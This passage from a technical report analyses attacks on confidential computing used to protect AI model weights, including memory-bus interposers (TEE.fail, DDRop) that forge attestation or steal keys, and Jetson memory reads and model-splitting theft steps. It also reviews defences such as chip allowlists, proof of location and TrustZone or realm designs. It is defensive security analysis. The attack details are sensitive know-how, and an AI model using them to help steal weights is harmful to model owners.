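The attack achieves less on AMD servers. Sakurai explains that stealing attestation keys depends on the processor keeping them in main memory, as SGX and TDX do. On AMD, TEE.fail instead took a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. The OpenSSL code was designed to take the same time whatever the secret was, which prevents leaks through timing but not through ciphertext. AMD's newer defence, ciphertext hiding, stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but the same ciphertext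 still passes along the wires to memory.

A thief attacking an AMD server in this way therefore has to reach the machine that is running the target program. Access to that one machine can be enough to get a secret shared by many. On an Intel server, the researchers took a private key from a program belonging to Secret Network, a blockchain service whose machines all share one master key. They used the private key to obtain the master key, and with it the confidential data of the whole network, without forging any attestation. A model key delivered to a confidential virtual machine also depends on a private key inside that machine, so a similar theft might expose the weights, although the researchers didn't test this.

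### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

Two related attacks on the older DDR4 memory appeared about a month before TEE.fail. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, defeated SGX attestation by monitoring encrypted memory traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker could reach protected data through an address they were allowed to use. The device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the devices used in the two attacks.

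TEE.fail extended the watching method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Battering RAM's technique is impractical on DDR5, but in September 2026 a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google found another way to interfere with DDR5 memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that drops selected memory writes, so the processor later reads the old contents and treats them as current.

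| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Cost of parts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Watches traffic | Up to $1,000 | False SGX attestation |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Watches traffic | Under $1,000 | Stolen Intel attestation keys; secrets from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 | False TDX attestation; access to another virtual machine's memory |

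DDRop's $159 cost excludes the labour of designing and assembling the device. But the team has published the designs and the attack software, so anyone building another would not have to repeat most of that work.

On Intel servers, DDRop lets an attacker forge a measurement without stealing the attestation key. The attacker starts their own virtual machine and uses the missing writes to replace its recorded measurement with that of an approved program. The genuine chip then signs a report containing the false measurement. The report would pass a key service's checks on the hardware, firmware and software, but the program actually running could copy the weights to a disk.

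TDX's stronger mode does not prevent this forgery, but it does block the other main attack, in which the attacker switches on a victim's debugging mode and copies its memory. In the default mode, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, and the attacker can restore the original data afterwards so that the victim's attestation looks normal. An owner using Intel servers therefore has some reason to require the stronger mode, especially where several tenants share a machine, though it would not make a hostile operator's machine safe.

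Some recent attacks on AMD servers need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes how software alone can extract the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors by exploiting flaws in the chip's security processor. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how hostile host software can read and alter a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent attacks like these. TEE.fail may be unable to extract attestation keys from AMD's chips, but that does not mean AMD attestation is harder to forge overall.

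### How the chip makers responded

Intel confirmed that the attack applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. In its *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained its earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. Jerry Bryant, an Intel spokesman, told Goodin that full protection would involve "significant trade-offs to Total Cost of Ownership". AMD said in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

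NVIDIA replied that physical controls, in addition to controls such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. But TEE.fail defeats TDX, so an owner following this advice would rely on the physical controls.

The companies' technical documents do state these limits, but excluding physical attacks is harder to defend at the edge than in the well-guarded buildings of large cloud companies. Goodin notes that the three chip makers and many of their customers promote TEEs for edge servers, which often stand in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. He also counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about the protection. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD would put physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point".

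New server hardware is unlikely to solve the problem soon. Sakurai considers it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix. In November, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD was building protection into the back of the silicon. The report concerns Versal, a line of reprogrammable chips, not the EPYC processors in confidential servers. Shielding the silicon would also leave the wires to separate memory modules exposed.

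NVIDIA's GPU memory protections don't stop TEE.fail either, because the attack targets the main processor's memory and, through it, the evidence the key service relies on.

### Who could carry it out, and where

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) divides potential thieves into five classes of "operational capacity", each defined by the people, time and money available for one operation:

| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation |
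|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

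An amateur could afford the equipment for TEE.fail but would lack the skill to develop the attack in a few days, although published designs partly make up for this in the case of DDRop. Access is a greater obstacle at most sites. RAND assumes that attackers in the two lowest classes start with no access to the target organisation, while a platform operator starts with all the access it needs. On an amateur's budget, such an operator could do what RAND would expect of a well-placed insider.

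In a guarded data centre, a thief has to get past locked doors, cameras and staff, then open a particular server unquestioned. A bribed technician could do this, which puts the attack in OC3. A state could also do it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access by law enforcement or a government among the ways to install a device, and strict rules for employees do not prevent this when the employer has to obey a legal order.

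A street cabinet or the back room of a shop may have only a lock and an alarm, so an OC2 thief could take the whole server, install a new operating system at home and work on it for weeks. This theft is obvious, unlike a quiet visit by a technician, so the owner can refuse further key requests from that machine. The weights in its memory disappear when the power goes off. The danger is greatest in the hours before someone notices, or when a repair worker opens the cabinet with permission.

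At a small telephone exchange or an edge provider's rented room, the main threat is a technician with a legitimate reason to be there. If the site has no permanent staff, nobody will notice the technician spending ten extra minutes at a rack. An OC3 group would need to recruit only one such person, and it could choose the least guarded of 20 sites.

A customer who wants to steal the model from a server in their own server room also employs the guards. They can switch off the cameras, choose when to attack and keep the machine open for a month. Google's connected version of Gemini runs on a customer-owned server with two Intel processors, so its key release could be exposed to this kind of attack. Nobody has published a successful attack on it, but TEE.fail and DDRop undermine VentureBeat's conclusion that even someone in physical possession of the hardware cannot access the model.

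### Lists of approved machines

The most useful remedy is to release the key only to particular chips. Each server processor has a unique identifier, which the chip maker's certificate ties to the attestation key. The owner, or an organisation the owner trusts, keeps a signed list of its machines' identifiers. A thief who extracts an attestation key from a second-hand server can still forge a report, but the report's certificate carries an identifier that is not on the list.

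Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, built a tool that does this for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although the Arm tests used an emulator. Checking the list added about 5 milliseconds to attestation on Intel servers, a delay users would not notice. The organisation can also remove a stolen or compromised machine without waiting for the chip maker to withdraw the machine's certificate.

Intel offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. AMD lets registered cloud companies use an attestation key that identifies the company, but this appears not to be open to other organisations. After WireTap, Secret Network adopted a list of known machines and stopped admitting new ones.

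A list slows repairs. If a technician replaces a failed processor at an edge site, the new chip cannot receive the key until someone checks and registers it. An owner can register spare servers in advance, but those spares then need the same protection as the servers in use.

Lists also help against attackers who divert an encrypted connection from the attested server to a compromised one. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that they could do this without the client noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection and that none prevented such attacks. Sakurai argues that checking the chip's identifier removes much of the danger, because a diverted connection could then reach only another approved machine. The risk applies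 to customers sending prompts as well as to owners sending keys.

All of this assumes that thieves cannot physically reach the listed machines, and Sakurai explicitly excludes thieves who can. A key extracted from a listed server carries the right identifier, and with DDRop the listed server signs the false report itself. A list therefore narrows the servers a thief could use from every server ever sold to those at the owner's chosen sites. This is a large gain in a guarded data centre and almost none in a dishonest customer's server room.

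### Proof of location

A list of chips does not by itself show where the chips are. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

One answer is Data Center Execution Assurance, a design set out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). It combines the chip maker's attestation with a second proof from the data centre's operator. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes these as two separate roots of trust. The second proof comes from a Trusted Platform Module, like the one in Google's certified server, or a virtual version. Sakurai cites figures of about 550 milliseconds to produce this proof with a physical chip and 300 with a virtual one. That is slow for a single request, but acceptable when a machine starts or renews a lease. The extra chip also adds vulnerabilities, and researchers have attacked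 such modules without physical access.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance takes a more laborious approach. Its members keep a shared register of chips and their locations, and add machines by majority vote. Evidence can include a member's visit to the site or radio tags that show tampering. This would be manageable for an edge network with GPUs in 20 cities, but for thousands of cabinets, the visits could cost more than the servers are worth.

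Proof of location is mostly evidence that a named organisation is responsible for the machine. If that organisation is an honest cloud company, a thief with a server at home cannot pass the check. But even an accurate proof may give the weights' owner no protection if the organisation is a customer who wants the weights. A server in the right building can also already have an interposer inside it.

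### Tamper detection and site audits

The known attacks require someone to fit a device between the processor and its memory, so the owner can watch for signs that the server has been opened. Fitting the device normally means switching the server off and removing a memory module. The owner could treat every unexplained restart as suspicious and withhold the key until somebody has inspected the machine. If the cabinet's power supply is unreliable, though, technicians would have to visit after every power cut, and users would face the delay of a distant server until the inspection was finished.

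A switch on the lid or a sensor in the rack can give earlier warning if it reports to the owner without going through the host's software, since an operator who controls the host could suppress the alarm there. Sensors also miss a device installed before they were active. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering during transport and set-up as possible routes of attack, so the owner would have to inspect each machine on arrival or control its delivery.

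Slow memory used to be another clue to tampering, because TEE.fail's second-hand equipment could not keep up with DDR5 at full speed and the researchers had to slow the memory down. DDRop runs at normal speed, so a server with that device inside would pass a speed check.

Periodic inspections are a poor way to catch an attack that lasts minutes. If inspections are evenly spaced and the thief doesn't know the dates, the chance of finding the device is roughly

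*chance of detection = time the device stays in place / time between inspections*

If a site is inspected every 90 days, a device left in place for a day has about a 1.1 percent chance of being found, and one left for an hour has a 0.05 percent chance. Quarterly inspections would require 80 visits a year for 20 sites, and 17,400 if all 4,350 of Akamai's edge locations held the model. Audits are more useful for checking that locks, cameras and visitor records work, because those operate between visits.

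An edge provider with locked racks, independent cameras and a short list of registered chips could make the attack difficult for OC1 and OC2 thieves and risky for a bribed technician. For the same measures to work in a customer's building, the owner has to control the rack by holding the only rack keys, receiving the alarms directly and sending its own staff for repairs. Google could release decryption keys only to the connected servers whose serial details it has recorded, but the customer maintains those servers and can open one whenever a part fails.

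## Models on small devices: the Jetson and Arm experiments

A robot, car or phone that runs its own model has no network delay, but its weights are the hardest to protect because the customer holds the device and can gain administrator access. Researchers have protected models of up to 8 gigabytes on such devices from hostile software, in some cases with little loss of speed, but none of these working systems is designed to resist physical attacks on the chips. NVIDIA's current robot computers also appear to lack the confidential mode of its server GPUs.

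### Copying a model from a Jetson

In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) copied every weight of three small models from a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older NVIDIA computer for robots. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 recognise images, and DistilBERT-Tiny processes text. The attack needed only root access, which is full administrator control of a Linux computer.

A Jetson's processor and GPU share one set of memory chips, whereas a server GPU has separate memory that its firewalls can close off in confidential mode. Naskar loaded each model on the Jetson with PyTorch, a common AI library, and got the physical addresses of the weights from NVIDIA's memory driver. A second program then read those addresses through a standard Linux file that represents the machine's memory. The copies matched the originals byte for byte, and the method didn't depend on any software flaw.

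Memory encryption alone does not prevent this kind of theft. According to NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption*, the newer Jetson Orin and Thor encrypt their memory by default to stop people from tapping the hardware. But the memory controller decrypts the data for the software that requests it, so a program with access to the addresses where the weights are stored can still read them. On a confidential server, by contrast, each virtual machine has its own key, which the host software cannot use.

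### Decrypting weights as they enter the accelerator

Naskar's remedy is to keep the weights encrypted in the shared memory and decrypt them only as they enter the accelerator, the part of the chip that runs the model. A circuit between the shared memory and the accelerator decrypts the weights and writes them into the accelerator's on-chip memory, which the main processor cannot access. The readable weights stay there only while the accelerator is using them. The key reaches the circuit over a private connection, so it never appears in the shared memory.

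The circuit handles 64 bytes at a time:

*W = C ⊕ E(K, n, a)*

*W* is a block of weights, *C* its ciphertext, *K* the key, *n* a number chosen for each model and *a* the block's address. *E* produces a string of random-looking bits, and ⊕ flips each bit of the ciphertext where that string has a 1. The string doesn't depend on the block's contents, so the circuit can calculate it while the ciphertext is still loading from memory.

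The address has to be part of the calculation. If two blocks used the same string, a thief could cancel it out by combining their ciphertexts:

*C₁ ⊕ C₂ = W₁ ⊕ W₂*

Some models contain long runs of zeros. If *W₂* is all zeros, the result is *W₁* itself.

Naskar timed the calculation and the memory fetch on three computers:

| Computer | Calculating the string | Fetching from memory |
|---|---|---|
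| Intel i9-12900H | 4.2 ns | 71.6 ns |
| Jetson AGX Xavier | 16.8 ns | 43.2 ns |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 12.1 ns | 38.7 ns |

The calculation finishes first on all three, so it should add almost no delay. The measurements are of encryption software standing in for a circuit that nobody has built.

The study's headline speed of 22.1 gigabytes per second is a projection for the Intel computer, not the Jetson. Naskar assumed that the circuit would add two clock cycles to every 128-cycle transfer, which leaves 128/130, or 98.5 percent, of the Intel computer's limit of 22.4 gigabytes per second. That would be slow for a language model, since an 8-gigabyte model that reads all its weights for every token could produce at most 2.8 tokens per second, with or without encryption.

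Naskar also calculates that existing memory encryption can waste up to 32 times the bandwidth, assuming it must fetch a whole 4-kilobyte page to decrypt any part of it. Server processors encrypt each 16-byte block separately, so the comparison doesn't apply to them.

The design has two gaps. The developer encrypts the weights before shipping them, but decryption depends on the physical address where each device later stores them. A device would have to load every model at a fixed address or re-encrypt it on arrival, and Naskar describes neither. An attacker can also alter the weights undetected, as Naskar acknowledges, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the weight. In a vehicle, that could make the model misclassify camera images.

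### TrustZone and Arm's newer realms

Most small devices already have a TEE, Arm's TrustZone. It splits the device into a normal half, which runs Linux or Android, and a secure half, whose memory the normal half cannot read. Manufacturers restrict what runs in the secure half because code there has such high privileges that a flaw can endanger the whole device. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) gives a memory limit of 32 megabytes for OP-TEE, a widely used operating system for the secure half, and notes that programs there usually cannot use the GPU. The paper's workshop slides add that some devices don't let outside developers use the secure half at all.

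Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds sealed virtual machines called realms. The hypervisor gives a realm memory and processor time but cannot read its contents. Realms can take memory page by page, so one can grow to fit its model, whereas TrustZone needs large continuous blocks. A realm also has fewer privileges than TrustZone's secure half, and neither can read the other's memory:

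| Program running in | Ordinary memory | TrustZone memory | Realm memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal half | Yes | No | No |
| TrustZone's secure half | Yes | Yes | No |
| Realm | Yes | No | Yes |

In Abdollahi and colleagues' design, the model owner checks a realm's attestation over the network and then sends the weights to the realm, much as NVIDIA's reference design releases a key. They had no access to a device with CCA, so they used Arm's official simulator. They ran eight models, first in a realm and then in an ordinary virtual machine. The models ranged from a 9-megabyte version of the image classifier AlexNet to TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights.

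The realm needed 17 to 23 percent more instructions for the same work (the study rounds the top figure down to 22). Much of the extra work comes from interruptions. Whenever a timer interrupts a realm, an additional layer of firmware has to handle it before the hypervisor can. The simulator doesn't reproduce the timing of real memory, so the instruction counts don't measure delay, and real hardware could be faster or slower than they suggest.

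### What the realm hides about the training data

Stolen weights can also expose the data used to train a model. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data. Models tend to behave differently on examples they have trained on, and the attacker trains a second model to recognise the difference. With the weights, the attacker can measure this behaviour in detail, but in this test the realm limited the attacker to the model's final answers.

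Abdollahi and colleagues tried the attack on AlexNet and ResNet18, using three image datasets and giving the attacker three different amounts of data. They report that the realm lowered the attacker's success rate by 12.4 percentage points for AlexNet and 4.2 for ResNet18, an average of 8.3. The ResNet18 figure leaves out one of the nine results. Including it raises that figure to 4.8 points and the overall average to 8.6.

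With that correction, the realm lowered the attack's success rate from 79 percent to 70, while guessing would score 50. This made the attack harder but did not prevent it. In three of the 18 comparisons, the attacker did better without the weights. An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them, so a better attack would probably show a larger benefit from the realm in those cases.

### WebAssembly on a Jetson

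Developers usually have to rewrite AI software for TrustZone, because the secure half lacks Linux functions and much of the standard C library. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that work by using WebAssembly, a portable program format that runs on many kinds of machine through a small runtime. The runtime sits in the secure half of a Jetson AGX Orin and decrypts the model with a key derived from one in the chip's fuses, so the device needs no internet connection. But the model's owner cannot stop a device from running the model by withholding a key.

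The study's two main figures, 22 and 6 percent, come from different tests with different baselines. A third comparison, also from its measurements, shows the cost relative to ordinary software:

| Test, run as WebAssembly in TrustZone | Compared with | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBench, a set of general calculations | The same calculations ported by hand to TrustZone | 22% |
| MobileNetV2, an image classifier | The same WebAssembly program on Linux | 6% |
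| MobileNetV2 | An ordinary program on Linux | 103% |

The 22 percent is the overhead of using WebAssembly instead of a manual port, and the 6 percent is the overhead of moving a WebAssembly program into TrustZone. A company that now runs MobileNetV2 as an ordinary program would see the model's processing time double. The researchers could not test a manual port of MobileNetV2 because the 14.9-megabyte program was too large for OP-TEE to load.

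The reported time per image is about 0.4 milliseconds in TrustZone and 0.2 milliseconds for the ordinary program. That is implausibly fast without a GPU or multithreading, since MobileNetV2 needs about 300 million multiplications per image. The figures are labelled as microseconds but are probably milliseconds. If so, the percentages would stay the same, but the protected version would take 207 milliseconds longer per image than the ordinary program, more than three times what the Singapore edge node saved per round trip.

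### An eight-billion-weight model in TrustZone

Much larger models can run in TrustZone if it can temporarily use memory and an accelerator from the normal half. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama-3-8B this way on a small Orange Pi computer. The model's weights take up 8 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Ordinary smartphones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory, so permanently reserving 8 gigabytes for one model would leave too little for other apps.

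In a simple version of the idea, preparing memory and loading and decrypting the weights delayed the model's start by 11.6 seconds, and the CPU then took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

The first improvement is to load and decrypt the next layer while the device computes the current one, which is possible because a model always needs its weights in the same order. The system can also keep the earliest layers in protected memory between requests, so the next answer starts sooner.

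The second improvement lets both halves share the neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for AI models. The normal half keeps the full NPU driver, about 60,000 lines of code that schedule jobs and manage power. The secure half has a driver of about 1,000 lines that takes control of the NPU while a protected job runs. Moving the full driver into the secure half would have given attackers far more code to search for flaws.

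Compared with unprotected software using the same loading method, the first token took 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer and later tokens came 1.3 to 4.9 percent more slowly, on average, depending on the model and test. The wait was still long because the board is slow. The NPU processed prompts 12.5 times as fast as the main processor, which cuts 164 seconds to about 13. Even a 5.2 percent slowdown would then add about 0.7 seconds, far more than the 84-millisecond round trip from Singapore to Mumbai. Users might accept the delay to keep their data on the device, but not to get faster answers.

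TrustZone does not encrypt memory by itself, so Wang, Shi and colleagues treat physical attacks on the memory chips as out of scope. A Jetson Orin encrypts the memory assigned to TrustZone, which would help against someone tapping the wires to the memory. But using the Jetson's GPU in this way would require a similar small driver for NVIDIA's hardware.

### Why splitting a model can fail

Running only part of a model inside the TEE reduces overhead. DarkneTZ, for example, places selected layers in TrustZone and leaves the rest outside, where they can use more memory and faster hardware. A thief can copy the outside layers but, in theory, cannot use them without the layers inside the TEE.

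This fails when the thief can make a good guess at the missing layers. Many owners start from a public model and fine-tune it with private data, which often changes the weights only slightly. A thief can then

1. download the public model,
2. replace its layers with the exposed layers from the device,
3. leave the public versions in place of the hidden layers, and
4. ask the device questions and train the copy on its answers.

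*TEESlice* (2024) measured how much keeping part of a model in a TEE helps by comparing stolen copies with copies made only from the model's answers to queries. Against the best earlier defence, the stolen copy was 3.85 times as accurate as the query-only copy, so most of the private model's value had leaked.

TEESlice's own method separates the private weights from the public ones before training. The public model stays unchanged outside the TEE, and private training changes only small added parts that run inside it. A thief who copies everything outside gets little beyond the public model. The stolen copy was 1.32 times as accurate as one made from the model's answers alone. The method suits a company that adds private training to an open model, but a developer that trained a closed model from scratch has no public part to leave outside.

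*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found that about half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. Some defences against such theft may remain unbroken only because few people have tried to break them.

### Why Slalom does not hide the weights

Slalom, a 2019 design by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, sends a model's heaviest calculations from a TEE to an untrusted GPU. It can hide the user's input from the GPU and detect wrong results, so it may look like a way to work without a confidential GPU.

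Suppose the TEE needs *y = Wx*, where *W* holds the weights and *x* the private input. It adds a secret random list *r* to the input, and the GPU calculates

*W(x + r) = Wx + Wr*

The TEE worked out *Wr* in advance, so it can subtract it and obtain *y*. To check the result, it picks another secret random list *s* and tests whether

*s · y = (sW) · x*

The TEE computes *sW* in advance, so the test takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. A wrong answer from the GPU would almost certainly fail the test.

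In both steps, the GPU needs *W* in readable form. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking a calculation and keeping a model secret are different goals. Slalom can protect a customer from a dishonest GPU operator, but it gives that operator the owner's weights.

### A 76-kilobyte model on a microcontroller

Microcontrollers, the tiny computers in sensors and appliances, have far less memory than a phone. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a board with 192 kilobytes of normal working memory and 64 kilobytes of secure memory. Its image classifier, a small ResNet, took up 76 kilobytes, too much for the secure memory.

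One Arm design adds a third area between TrustZone's normal and secure halves. The model and its software occupy normal memory, but the secure half locks that memory whenever the model is idle. To run the model, the secure half turns off interrupts so no other program can take over, then unlocks the memory, and locks it again before the normal software resumes. This keeps inference code out of the secure half, which needs only 1,523 lines of trusted code instead of 34,865. A bug in the inference code could still leak the model, but would not expose the device's other secrets.

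Each protected inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07 percent) more than an unprotected version in normal memory. That overhead excludes setting up the protected area, which takes 77 milliseconds and usually happens once per session, and authorising a user, which takes 457 milliseconds. An optional signed proof that the approved model produced a result adds another 230 milliseconds each time.

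The owner can also limit how many times a customer runs the model. The secure half keeps the count in permanent storage that the normal software cannot reset, so restarting the device does not set it back to zero. A low limit makes it harder to copy the model using its answers.

Kiri and colleagues encrypted only the last three layers, about half the model, so a ResNet tuned from a public version could be open to the attack that *TEESlice* describes. Their system can also protect the whole model, but set-up would take about 140 milliseconds per session instead of 77 if the time kept rising at the measured rate.

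### Which models these methods suit

The tests cover a wide range of sizes, but their overhead figures measure different things:

| Source | Largest model | Overhead | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiri and colleagues | 76 KB, half of it private | 0.07% more time | Same model, unprotected |
| Vandenberghe and colleagues | 14 MB | 6% more time | Same WebAssembly program on Linux |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | 1.2 GB | 17–23% more instructions | Ordinary virtual machine, simulated |
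| Wang, Shi and colleagues | 8 GB | 5–28% longer to first token | Same loading method, unprotected |
| Naskar | No protected model run | 1.5% less bandwidth, projected | Calculated memory limit |

Small classifiers are the best fit today. A sensor that can wait a second for a result loses almost nothing by using VECODI, and it keeps working without a network. Models of around 10 megabytes can run in TrustZone on a Jetson's main processor, but without the GPU they may take hundreds of milliseconds per image. Language models with several billion weights can run on a device with a suitable NPU driver, if users can wait many seconds for the first token.

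Robot models need a large memory and a fast accelerator, and none of these systems has combined the two with a short delay. In Pohland and colleagues' tests, π0.5 ran 84 milliseconds faster on an A100 than on a Jetson Thor. With the 20-millisecond round trip measured in Singapore, the A100 would still answer 64 milliseconds sooner, even if the Thor on the robot ran the model unprotected. The A100 is too old to support confidential mode, but on a newer server GPU that is at least as fast, confidential mode could add 64 milliseconds and the response would still arrive as soon as the Thor's.

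### Current robot and vehicle computers

Jetson Thor has a Blackwell GPU, the same generation as the B200, but it doesn't appear to support confidential mode. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, a developer asked how to turn the mode on and was told that it seemed to be for discrete GPUs only. NVIDIA presents Jetson Thor as a way to run vision-language-action models locally, such as Isaac GR00T N1.5. That model is open, so its weights need no protection, but a company with a closed robot model would need another way to keep its weights from the robot's buyer.

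The developer kit for DRIVE AGX Thor, the version for vehicles, has 64 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold any of the models in these tests. Its main processor is the Neoverse V3AE, and Arm's *A CPU Foundation for the Automotive Industry* lists CCA among that processor's features. NVIDIA or the carmaker would still have to supply software that makes realms available. Even then, a realm would protect only work on the main processor. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, describes extensions to other accelerators as research prototypes.

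Industrial robots could also use NVIDIA's IGX T7000, which combines a Thor chip with a separate RTX PRO 6000 GPU. That GPU's family supports confidential mode in servers, but the mode usually relies on an Intel or AMD processor, and the IGX has an Arm processor. An owner would need NVIDIA to confirm that confidential mode works on the IGX before trusting it with secret weights.

Who owns a device may matter more for protecting its model than which chips it uses. Waymo operates its cars as a fleet and can control who opens them, while a Tesla buyer can keep the car in a private garage for years. Oesch and colleagues advise defenders to assume that a well-equipped attacker will extract something useful from a captured device. They warn that a stolen model also helps attackers design images that fool the same model in other vehicles. They discuss giving each device's copy a hidden fingerprint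 so that the model's owner can trace a leak. They also discuss installing different models on different devices, although nobody has yet shown that this protects the rest of a fleet.
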